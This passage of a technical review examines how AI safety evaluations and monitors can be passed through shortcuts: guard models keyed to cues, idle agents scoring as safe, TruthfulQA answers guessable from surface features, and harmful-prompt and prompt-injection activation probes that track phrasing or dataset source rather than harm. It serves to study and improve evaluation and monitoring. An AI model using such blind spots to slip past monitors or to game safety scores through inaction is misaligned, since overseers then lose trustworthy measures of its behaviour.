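A lookup table can show that a benchmark is passable without understanding, but not how any particular guard passes it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found some evidence against reliance on tool names in AgentHarm-Traj, where 16 tool calls appear with the same arguments under both labels. TS-Guard's average risk score for these calls was 0.92 when they were labeled unsafe and 0.41 when they were labeled safe, and no call scored higher when labeled safe. The guard must therefore have responded to something besides the tool and its arguments, such as the request.

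One cue in AgentDojo-Traj accompanies every unsafe step and some of the safe ones. All seven of the screened guards blocked safe steps more often when the cue was present. The gap was 74.09 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of 10.48 points, even though rewording the cue did not change its blocking on average.

The rewording covered 64 steps, half of them safe. The 95% range for Luna's change in blocking rate was about three points either way. Haiku's blocking rate fell by 8.33 points, entirely because it fell by 16.67 points on the safe steps. Both guards showed a correlation with the cue, but only Haiku was detectably sensitive to the cue's wording.

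Luna's result does not fully rule out an effect of the cue. Since Luna blocked every unsafe step throughout, the range still allows an effect of around six points on safe steps. Haiku's 16.67 points also do not measure how much of its 74-point gap the cue causes, because a reworded cue can still convey much of the same information, and the new wording may change what a careful reader would conclude about the step.

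### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also track a model's general ability, and how closely it does so can depend on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared 20 models' R-Judge results with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly clears.

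Correlations from small panels of models are unreliable here. With the first nine models, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85. The audit also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but this correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When the audit drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in magnitude, positive or negative.

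After adjusting for scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the audit found no association in the larger panel between success on customer-service tasks and safety on R-Judge, AgentHarm or InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark. This is weak evidence of independence, because with only 18 models the audit had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.62 or higher. Each model also ran only once per benchmark, and MMLU and GPQA do not measure skill with tools.

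After the same adjustment, the strongest remaining association was between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they should correlate, and the correlation does not show that either measures safety more broadly.

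AgentHarm has a more direct problem with capability, because its safety score treats a failed attempt at a harmful task the same as a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on this measure and had the second-lowest GPQA score. Inability cannot fully explain such scores, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and was among the less safe models. But a developer cannot tell from the score alone whether Llama refused or failed.

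### Agents that do nothing

For an agent, doing nothing is the equivalent of giving a constant answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes them because the scorer only checks that the bookings end up correct, which here means unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while a GPT-4o agent passed 35%. The problem is much smaller in the benchmark's retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of 115.

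τ-bench measures competence, so an idle agent that passes is plainly an error. Safety benchmarks are harder to fix because doing nothing often is harmless. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that would cause harm if carried out carelessly. Its main safety score is the share of tasks with no violation in any of five attempts, so an agent that never acted would score 100%. The benchmark does record separately whether the agent finished the task safely or stopped to ask the user, which would give such an agent away.

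Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, measured how much this matters for agents that operate phones. They collected 700 moments at which the next action could cause harm. In one, the user has asked for a song, and the screen shows a subscription page that requires payment. A safe agent asks the user before paying, and an unsafe one taps the subscription button. An agent might also tap somewhere irrelevant, which would be harmless too.

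AutoGLM 9B, a phone agent, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89.6%. But AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, compared with 62.0% for Gemini. In the other 71.5%, AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action but did nothing useful. These failures were generally more common among agents that did worse on ordinary phone tasks, and they increased when the researchers removed the visual input, so they seem to reflect limited ability.

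One response is to leave inaction out of the score. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, excludes refusals and failures caused by lack of ability, and warns that a high score on the remaining cases need not imply broad competence. The phone results show how this can mislead. In cases where the agent did something relevant, AutoGLM chose the safe action 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for another agent, Kimi 2.5. But across all cases, Kimi took the safe action 37.3% of the time, almost twice as often as AutoGLM. Tang and colleagues therefore report the rates of safe, unsafe and useless actions separately.

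Running an idle agent is an easy test for benchmarks that score completed tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks delegated to agents, includes an agent that sends a fixed reply and never calls a tool, and this agent passed none of the 397 tasks.

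## TruthfulQA: answering without seeing the question

Evasive answers also raise a model's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) counted an answer as truthful if it said nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score as perfectly truthful. They scored informativeness separately to catch this. In the multiple-choice versions, a model can instead work out many of the answers from the options alone.

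TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and superstitions. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right. They kept 437 questions and added 380 that they didn't test. They aimed to test for "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model makes because people often write them. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while a smaller one said that the mirror would shatter. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person.

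Each question came with lists of true and false reference answers, which helped graders judge a model's written answers. The lists included several variations of the same answer to match as many replies as possible. Lin and colleagues then reused these lists as multiple-choice options. In the version called MC1, one true answer appears with several false ones. Lin and colleagues originally scored MC1 by computing the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. Other researchers later began showing models all the options at once, which lets a model compare them.

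Lin and colleagues checked for artifacts in the questions, but neither of their checks could detect a pattern in the answers. They reworded the questions, and scores hardly changed. They also changed a few words to turn misconceptions into ordinary trivia (asking about mops instead of broomsticks, for example), and larger models did better on the trivia. Odd phrasing therefore doesn't explain the poor results.

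### Eliminating options by logic

In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) analyzed 256 of the MC1 questions and found two tricks that work using only the answer options.

The first trick works because each question has exactly one correct option. If option A implies option B, then A cannot be correct, because B would be correct too. For example, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine, and three of the four options say yes. Two of those give a reason (miracles, or Jesus having done it), so each implies the third, which says only that it is possible. Both can therefore be ruled out, leaving a plain yes and a plain no. Two options that mean the same thing can both be ruled out for the same reason. Turner estimates that this trick alone identifies the answer to at least a quarter of the questions.

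The second trick is to pick the odd one out. The true answer tends to look different because the false options are often variations on one misconception. This trick was right 73% of the time, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 60% for GPT-4 at its release.

Turner's decision tree applies both tricks, then guesses from the smaller set of remaining options. Based on his hand labels, it should score 79.6%, about one point below the best published result in November 2024. Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in the first trick, so the 79.6% may be a slight overestimate. When Turner had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks without seeing the question, it scored 66.6%. Even that score may partly reflect knowledge, because a model looking for the odd one out might pick an answer it recognizes as true.

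### A version with two options

In response, Evans, Chua and Lin released a version with one true and one false answer per question (*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, 2025). They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, matched it to the true answer in format and length. Neither of Turner's tricks works with only two options. The released file has 790 pairs because 27 questions had no suitable false answer.

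They also argued that models had not been using the tricks much. Scores on the two versions correlated closely, and nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the longer lists, so the extra options did not seem to help.

This comparison rules out heavy use of the tricks but not moderate use, because a guess is right 50% of the time with two options but only about 22% of the time on MC1. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest. It would score 80% on the binary version and 69% on MC1. If tricks doubled its guessing accuracy on MC1, it would score 78% there, still below its binary score. The correlation doesn't show whether models use the tricks either, since more capable models would do better on both versions with or without them. Evans and colleagues recommended the new version anyway, in case future models exploited the old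 one.

### Six surface features

In September 2026, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues audited the binary version of TruthfulQA in *Judging by the Cover*. They reduced each answer to six numbers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how often it hedges (such as with "probably"), its length in words, its average word length, and the share of its words that are distinct. A logistic regression on these numbers correctly labeled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.715. They gave it no questions and kept both answers to each question on the same side of every train-test split.

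Negation is the most informative feature. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, so picking the answer that opens with a negation, and guessing at random when both or neither do, is right 59.5% of the time. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC falls to 0.592. Length, which Evans and colleagues had tried to match, contributes little, as true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6.

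Namjoo and colleagues point out that their classifier's 68.9% is higher than the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, which was 66.9%. The comparison favors their classifier because it had trained on other TruthfulQA answers. More than a year earlier, Evans and colleagues had also reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to a human baseline on the binary version.

Whether the negation cue is a flaw is debatable, because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. But a model that always denied the claim implied by a question would score well on such a test without any knowledge of the subject, and it would score badly on questions where a surprising claim is true.

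The same six features predict the labels in other benchmarks to very different degrees:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting made-up medical answers | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA (binary) | Misconceptions | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 55.8% | 0.591 |
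| FEVER | Fact-checking | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice science | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 50.2% | 0.509 |

OpenBookQA has the second-highest accuracy here and an AUROC near chance. Three quarters of its options are wrong, so a constant answer gets 75%.

In HaluEval QA, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the length-related features, the AUROC drops to 0.544. *HaluEval* (2023) explains that ChatGPT wrote the made-up answers, which probably accounts for the difference in length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had already documented the length pattern, and Turner's post reported that a single cutoff at 27 characters classifies 93.3% of the answers correctly. The artifact also appears in HaluBench, a later benchmark with 10,000 of its 14,900 test items copied from HaluEval QA. The six features reach an AUROC of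 0.971 on those items.

### Pruning the pairs that leak most

Namjoo and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that removes pairs until the six features stop working. It gives each pair $i$ a score for how much it reinforces the pattern:

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}.$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature $f$, in standard deviations. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference over the dataset, and $\beta_f$ is the feature's weight in the logistic regression. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the pair's difference has the same sign as the dataset average and 0 otherwise. A pair gets a high score if only its true answer contains a negation. If only the false answer contains one, negation adds nothing to the score, so the pair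 is likely to be kept and to offset pairs of the first kind.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Remove the pair with the highest score.
2. Refit the regression, recompute the scores and measure the AUROC again by cross-validation.
3. Repeat until the AUROC is at or below a chosen threshold.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that keep the AUROC at or below the threshold.

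Refitting is necessary because each removal changes which pairs matter. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in order of score, the AUROC never fell below 0.583. With refitting and a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and later restored. The AUROC on the 476 pairs is 0.528.

The algorithm runs until it reaches a figure like this, so the figure is not independent evidence that the subset is clean. The same problem affects a comparison with AFLite, an older method that removes whatever a classifier can predict from text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's content). AFLite left an AUROC of 0.603 at the same subset size, but that score was measured with the six features that Audit-Prune targets. A fairer test would use a third classifier that neither method had used.

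Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. All 37 categories in the binary version remain, but the superstitions category, where the right answer is often "nothing happens," kept only 6 of its 22 pairs. Nutrition kept 3 of 16, while the general misconceptions category kept 78 of 100.

Namjoo and colleagues ran 14 open models on both versions to check whether the smaller benchmark still ranks models in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.915. For random subsets of 476 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.961 and fell below 0.915 in 8% of cases, so pruning disturbed the ranking slightly more than removing pairs at random usually does. The models range from a small version of GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and most reasonable tests would rank such a varied group in roughly the same order.

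### Reversing the cues

A counter-correlated test gives more direct evidence. Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write new questions about misconceptions, giving the false answers the cues that usually mark true ones. The false answers are longer, contain hedges and begin with a negation, while the true ones are short, plain assertions. One false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second model checked the labels, then the researchers did, leaving 131 pairs.

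They trained nine truth classifiers on the internal representations of language models, once with all of TruthfulQA and once with the pruned pairs. Training on the pruned pairs significantly improved five of the nine on the reversed test, including these three:

| Underlying model | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on 476 pruned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
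| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |

Chance is 50%, so the first Llama classifier was following the cues rather than the truth. Random pairs gave no such improvement, so the choice of pairs made the difference, not their number. On 131 ordinary factual questions, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine. These cues are therefore a concern for anyone who trains a truth probe on TruthfulQA.

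But pruning didn't fully solve the problem. The Llama classifier's accuracy rose only to about chance, and the six-feature classifier got every reversed pair wrong even after training on the pruned data. Pruning had probably made the six-feature classifier's weights smaller without changing their signs. The test also exaggerates the cues, with two or three negation words in each false answer.

### Whether models use the leak

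The reversed test uses classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show that a language model uses the same cues when it simply answers the questions. A dataset can leak its answers through a cue that a model barely uses. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%, about 31 points below the score from a length cutoff, so it can't have been relying much on length.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this on common-sense benchmarks whose options leak the answer. They built a set of 820 questions by searching the datasets for pairs that could share the same two options but have opposite answers. A model that ignores the question can get only half of these right. The ranking of 12 models barely changed from the original data (Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was about 0.9), so leaks did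 not explain why some models ranked above others. However, the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on the options to a similar extent. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) looked at more tasks and found that models trained on full inputs sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and data.

A model can also succeed without the question because it knows which answer is true, rather than because it has found a cue. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone, and it picked the true answer in 83% of binary TruthfulQA pairs. Some of that accuracy could come from knowledge. For example, one of the true answers is that Al-Qaeda caused the 9/11 attacks, which a model could recognize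 as true without the question. The six-feature result is lower but easier to interpret, because word counts contain no facts about the world.

Models can also infer the missing question from the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning that models produced when they saw only the options of grade-school science questions. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing a number because it looked messy. In other cases, the model guessed the question and answered that. The guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. A model that infers the question is using some of the knowledge the benchmark was meant to test, although its written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answer.

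### Why a failed baseline proves little

A low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is clean, either. Feng and colleagues describe these baselines as hypothesis tests, in which a failed baseline rules out only the pattern the researcher thought to try. They cite SWAG, a dataset whose creators chose wrong answers that fooled a set of partial-input classifiers. BERT, a stronger model, then solved it easily with the full input.

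The six features also miss much of the leak in SNLI. Their AUROC there is only 0.591, which suggests a mild problem, but the hypothesis-only model that Feng and colleagues trained gets about 70% of the items right. The AUROC of 0.528 on the pruned TruthfulQA has the same limitation, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. Their pruning targets six features of the answers, so it could leave any other cue in place, including one that depends on the question and answer together. For example, if true answers tended to repeat fewer of the question's words, no check on the answers alone would find that pattern.

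This has already happened with another cleaned benchmark, GoldenSwag, which was made by filtering the common-sense test HellaSwag, partly because models could often answer without the question. Models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. A next step for TruthfulQA would be to fine-tune the same model on the 476 pruned pairs and see how far its 83% score falls.

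*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found no leak in the four-choice questions of LEXam, a law exam benchmark. The options only refer to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"), so they mean nothing without it. Chandak and colleagues suggest removing the options. The model then writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer.

TruthfulQA's original task was similar, and people graded the answers. Lin and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 as graders. These models agreed with people on truthfulness about 90% of the time or more, but the automatic grading was strongly biased toward calling longer answers informative. Length can therefore still affect scores through the grader after the answer options are removed.

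## Harmful-prompt probes: word counts and unseen datasets

The cues in TruthfulQA come from the way people wrote its answers. Training data for harmful-prompt probes usually has a cruder problem, because researchers take the harmful prompts from one dataset and the harmless prompts from another. They then train a probe on the model's activations at the last token. Developers like these probes because the model computes the activations anyway, so checking every prompt takes almost no extra compute.

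If every harmful prompt comes from dataset A and every harmless one from dataset B, anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found an extreme case in a popular pairing, AdvBench (520 harmful instructions) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions). The AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and most Alpaca prompts don't, so final punctuation alone separates them almost perfectly. A probe on the last token is very well placed to learn this difference.

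Most differences between datasets are less obvious, but probes can detect them too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets, six with only malicious prompts and five with only harmless ones. Fomin then trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time when given one model's activations.

### A random split and a word counter

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset at a time, took at most 500 prompts from each, and tested probes on a random 20% of the prompts. Accuracy was consistently above 98%. But the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, so a probe that only recognized which dataset a prompt came from would have done just as well, and it would also have passed a label-shuffling check.

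Wang and colleagues then trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the same splits, using only counts of words and short word sequences, not activations. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most combinations. They took this as a sign that the probes might also rely on surface patterns.

Equal accuracy is a reason to suspect that the probes use the same features as the word-count baseline, but does not prove it. The baseline does show that the splits are too easy to distinguish a harm detector from a word counter. In the same study, another reason for suspicion is that probes on a model's first layer, which has barely begun to combine the words of the prompt, already reached 94% to 98% on one pair of datasets.

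Probes sometimes beat word-count baselines by a wider margin. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier trained on weighted word counts did significantly worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) made such baselines a formal part of its audit. Its probes beat a bag-of-words classifier by at least 10 points in most settings, but in one comparison on Llama, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995.

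### Harmful prompts from new datasets

For the next test, Wang and colleagues used Alpaca as the harmless training set and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one. With seven language models, this gave 14 probes, which they tested on three datasets not used to train the probes.

| Test set | Contents | Accuracy | Fall from the random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2–95.2% | 4.2–20.8 points |
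| HarmBench | Harmful | 0.0–30.5% | 69.1–99.4 points |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43.4% | 56.2–99.0 points |

(The text of the paper gives the range of the falls as 15 to 99 points, but its table contains falls as small as 4.2.)

These probes would be useless as harm detectors at their original threshold, but it is less clear why. Each test set contains only one class, so accuracy is just the share of prompts on the correct side of the threshold. If every score dropped by the same amount on new data, a probe could still rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one but classify them all as harmless, scoring 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench. Moving the threshold would completely fix that probe, but not one that no longer ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would distinguish the two cases.

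Their table does put limits on it. Let $t$ be the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags and $f$ the share of harmless ones. A flagged harmful prompt always scores above an unflagged harmless one, and an unflagged harmful prompt always scores below a flagged harmless one, so

$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t).$$

The Gemma 27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged none of HarmBench and 10.2% of Dolly. Because these rates come from a single threshold, the probe's AUROC on the two sets could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90.

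The table still rules out a pure threshold shift in most cases. Nine of the 14 probes flagged HarmBench prompts less often than harmless Dolly prompts, but a probe that ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag the harmful ones more often at any threshold. The upper bounds on AUROC for those nine probes range from 0.83 to 0.95, and the actual values may be far lower.

The form of the prompts may be one cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions. A probe that had learned to classify questions as harmful would miss AdvBench prompts such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally" and flag Dolly prompts such as a question about how hardwood differs from softwood. This is a guess, but it fits the results, including the especially low scores of the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions.

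### Separating the threshold from the ranking

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured both. He trained probes on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts with the final punctuation removed, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful prompts. He then applied the probes to 70 matched pairs, each containing a harmful and a harmless request with the same topic and similar framing. For example, one request might be about deploying malware and the other about analyzing it after an attack.

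Each error rate below is the average of the share of harmful prompts missed and the share of harmless prompts blocked. The rates at the original threshold are calculated from the published counts. For the last column, Schwarz chose a new threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on others, without changing the probe.

| Model | AUROC, original task | AUROC, matched pairs | Error, original threshold | Error, new threshold |
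|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 37% | 23% |

On the original task, the same error was below 4%. A new threshold removes between a third and a half of the error on the pairs, so the threshold objection is partly correct, but most of the error comes from incorrect ranking. Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. However, a harmless request about malware can score above a harmful request about a milder topic, so no single threshold works for all topics.

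Schwarz also compared the probes with classifiers based on word and character counts, a check that the Naive Bayes result shows is needed. These classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the original task, close to the probes' scores. On the matched pairs they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely above chance, while the probes scored 0.701 to 0.860. Two classifiers can therefore score nearly the same on an easy test even when they have learned different things.

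The activations contain more information than these probes extract. New classifiers that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, but a word-count classifier trained the same way reached 0.955. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and the wording evidently contained plenty of clues even with the topic held fixed.

### Keeping the sentence and removing the harm

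Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue by editing prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for an edited prompt is harmless, and low accuracy therefore means that the probe still calls it harmful. (One passage in the paper predicts that a good probe would do worse on the edited prompts, which is the wrong way round.)

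The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the edited prompts, which were harmless, so accuracy fell by 63 to 91 points, to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o paraphrased the edited prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping their harmless meaning, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning typical ways of phrasing a request. They also tested the probes on harmless prompts from the XSTest dataset that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The false alarm rate was 40% to 80%, which they attributed to trigger words.

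The first edit is the strongest evidence in the paper because it changes the content and little else, but it has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some of the edited prompts may therefore be slightly garbled versions of harmful ones, which a language model could represent much like the originals. Second, a prompt's score could drop a long way after the edit and still be above the threshold, as happened with Schwarz's pairs, where the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests but usually ranked them below their harmful partners.

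The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. These probes may classify unfamiliar text as harmless, as the probes in the unseen-dataset test mostly did, and then any thorough rewording would raise accuracy on harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless versions. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probes depend on the phrasing, in which case they would stop flagging those prompts too, or whether the content matters and they would keep flagging them.

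The trigger-word result does not hold for all probes. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but the same probes blocked most of the harmless requests in his matched pairs. A low false alarm rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

Each of the four checks revealed more about the problem than the one before. The probes passed the random-split test, but the word counts gave reason to doubt that test. The probes then failed on the held-out datasets, though this didn't show why. Only the edited prompts pointed to a particular cue, phrasing, and that evidence would have been stronger with AUROCs and the missing paraphrases.

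This does not imply that language models cannot recognize harm. When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts were malicious, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time.

### Training on more varied data

Training on only one pair of datasets may explain the collapse in Wang and colleagues' table. Fomin trained probes on all but one of a large collection of datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. These drops are much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, although the Llama probe still detected only 43% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 91% of AdvBench prompts.

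The overlap between label and source cannot explain the whole gap, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points in five datasets with a real mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Removing 14 features that Fomin identified as dataset-specific changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that such features cause the gap.

Holding out one dataset can also be too lenient a test if a similar one stays in the training set. AdvBench and HarmBench prompts produce similar activations, and when Fomin held out both together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Llorente-Saguer's more optimistic result needs the same caution. After he removed the final punctuation, a direction fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca averaged an AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models, but the test set combined unseen datasets, including HarmBench, with more prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca.

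David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, replied to Wang and colleagues more directly. They avoided the threshold problem by comparing each held-out harmful dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts and reporting AUROC. A Llama probe scored 0.81 on HarmBench, a good deal better than a catch rate of 43% suggests. Adding a short instruction after the prompt, asking the model to classify it, raised the score to 0.91. On average, asking for a meaningless choice between "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

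More datasets don't help if they all share the same cue, a problem that also affects evaluation-awareness probes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect when an agent has just read an injected instruction. The usual harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so position and text length predict the label. A classifier given seven such numbers and no activations reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 even on applications it had not trained on, so holding out applications would not have exposed this cue.

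Comparing each attack with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection, did expose the problem. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins at the default threshold. Kale and Vishwanath cut that figure to 17% by adding clean twins and harmless text in the attack's formatting to the training data. In new applications, the retrained probes flagged only 6% of clean twins, but they also flagged just 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 95%. Their ranking of those attacks against the clean twins improved from 0.78 to 0.85, so the drop in detection is at least partly due to the threshold.

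### Probes in production

Companies have started using such probes anyway, with more varied training data and a second check on uncertain cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included difficult harmless prompts, and they set the thresholds on different data from the test sets. They found that probes needed both varied training data and a better design to generalize broadly. They got the best results by passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work, though the methods did little against attackers who adapt to them.

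Anthropic's system uses a linear probe as a first filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%. It is acceptable for a first filter to respond partly to topic, since the second classifier can clear a harmless chemistry question. An earlier version flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The refusal rate shows that the system is tolerable for users, but it isn't evidence about what the probe detects.

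*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) splits conversations into more than a million chunks and labels each one separately, so a harmful request and the refusal that follows it get opposite labels. A probe therefore can't succeed just by recognizing where the conversation came from. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. But a language model also assigned the labels, so a probe trained on them could learn that model's mistakes along with its judgments about harm.

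## Preference benchmarks whose good and bad responses differ in style

Harmful-prompt datasets often take each class from a different source. Preference benchmarks, which test reward models, can have the same problem within each item, because the good and bad responses often come from different writers.

Each item consists of a prompt $x$, a "chosen" response that the benchmark's makers consider better, and one or more "rejected" responses. A reward model gets the item right if it gives the chosen response the highest score $r(x,y)$. Most reward models also learn from such pairs, by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula:

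$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores of the good and bad responses matters, so anything that adds the same amount to both, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out. A cue is useful only if it differs between the responses, as style is likely to when they have different writers.

Benchmark makers use different writers for the good and bad responses because they need one that is clearly worse, and good models don't reliably produce it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) lists the usual solutions: taking the rejected response from a smaller model, injecting errors, or choosing a response that people or language models scored low. Even with the last method, the writer's identity can predict the label, since better models write more of the winning responses. Training data can have the same problem. For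 *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), people compared pairs of responses to more than 40,000 prompts, and each pair came from two different models.

### Notation and labels in RewardBench

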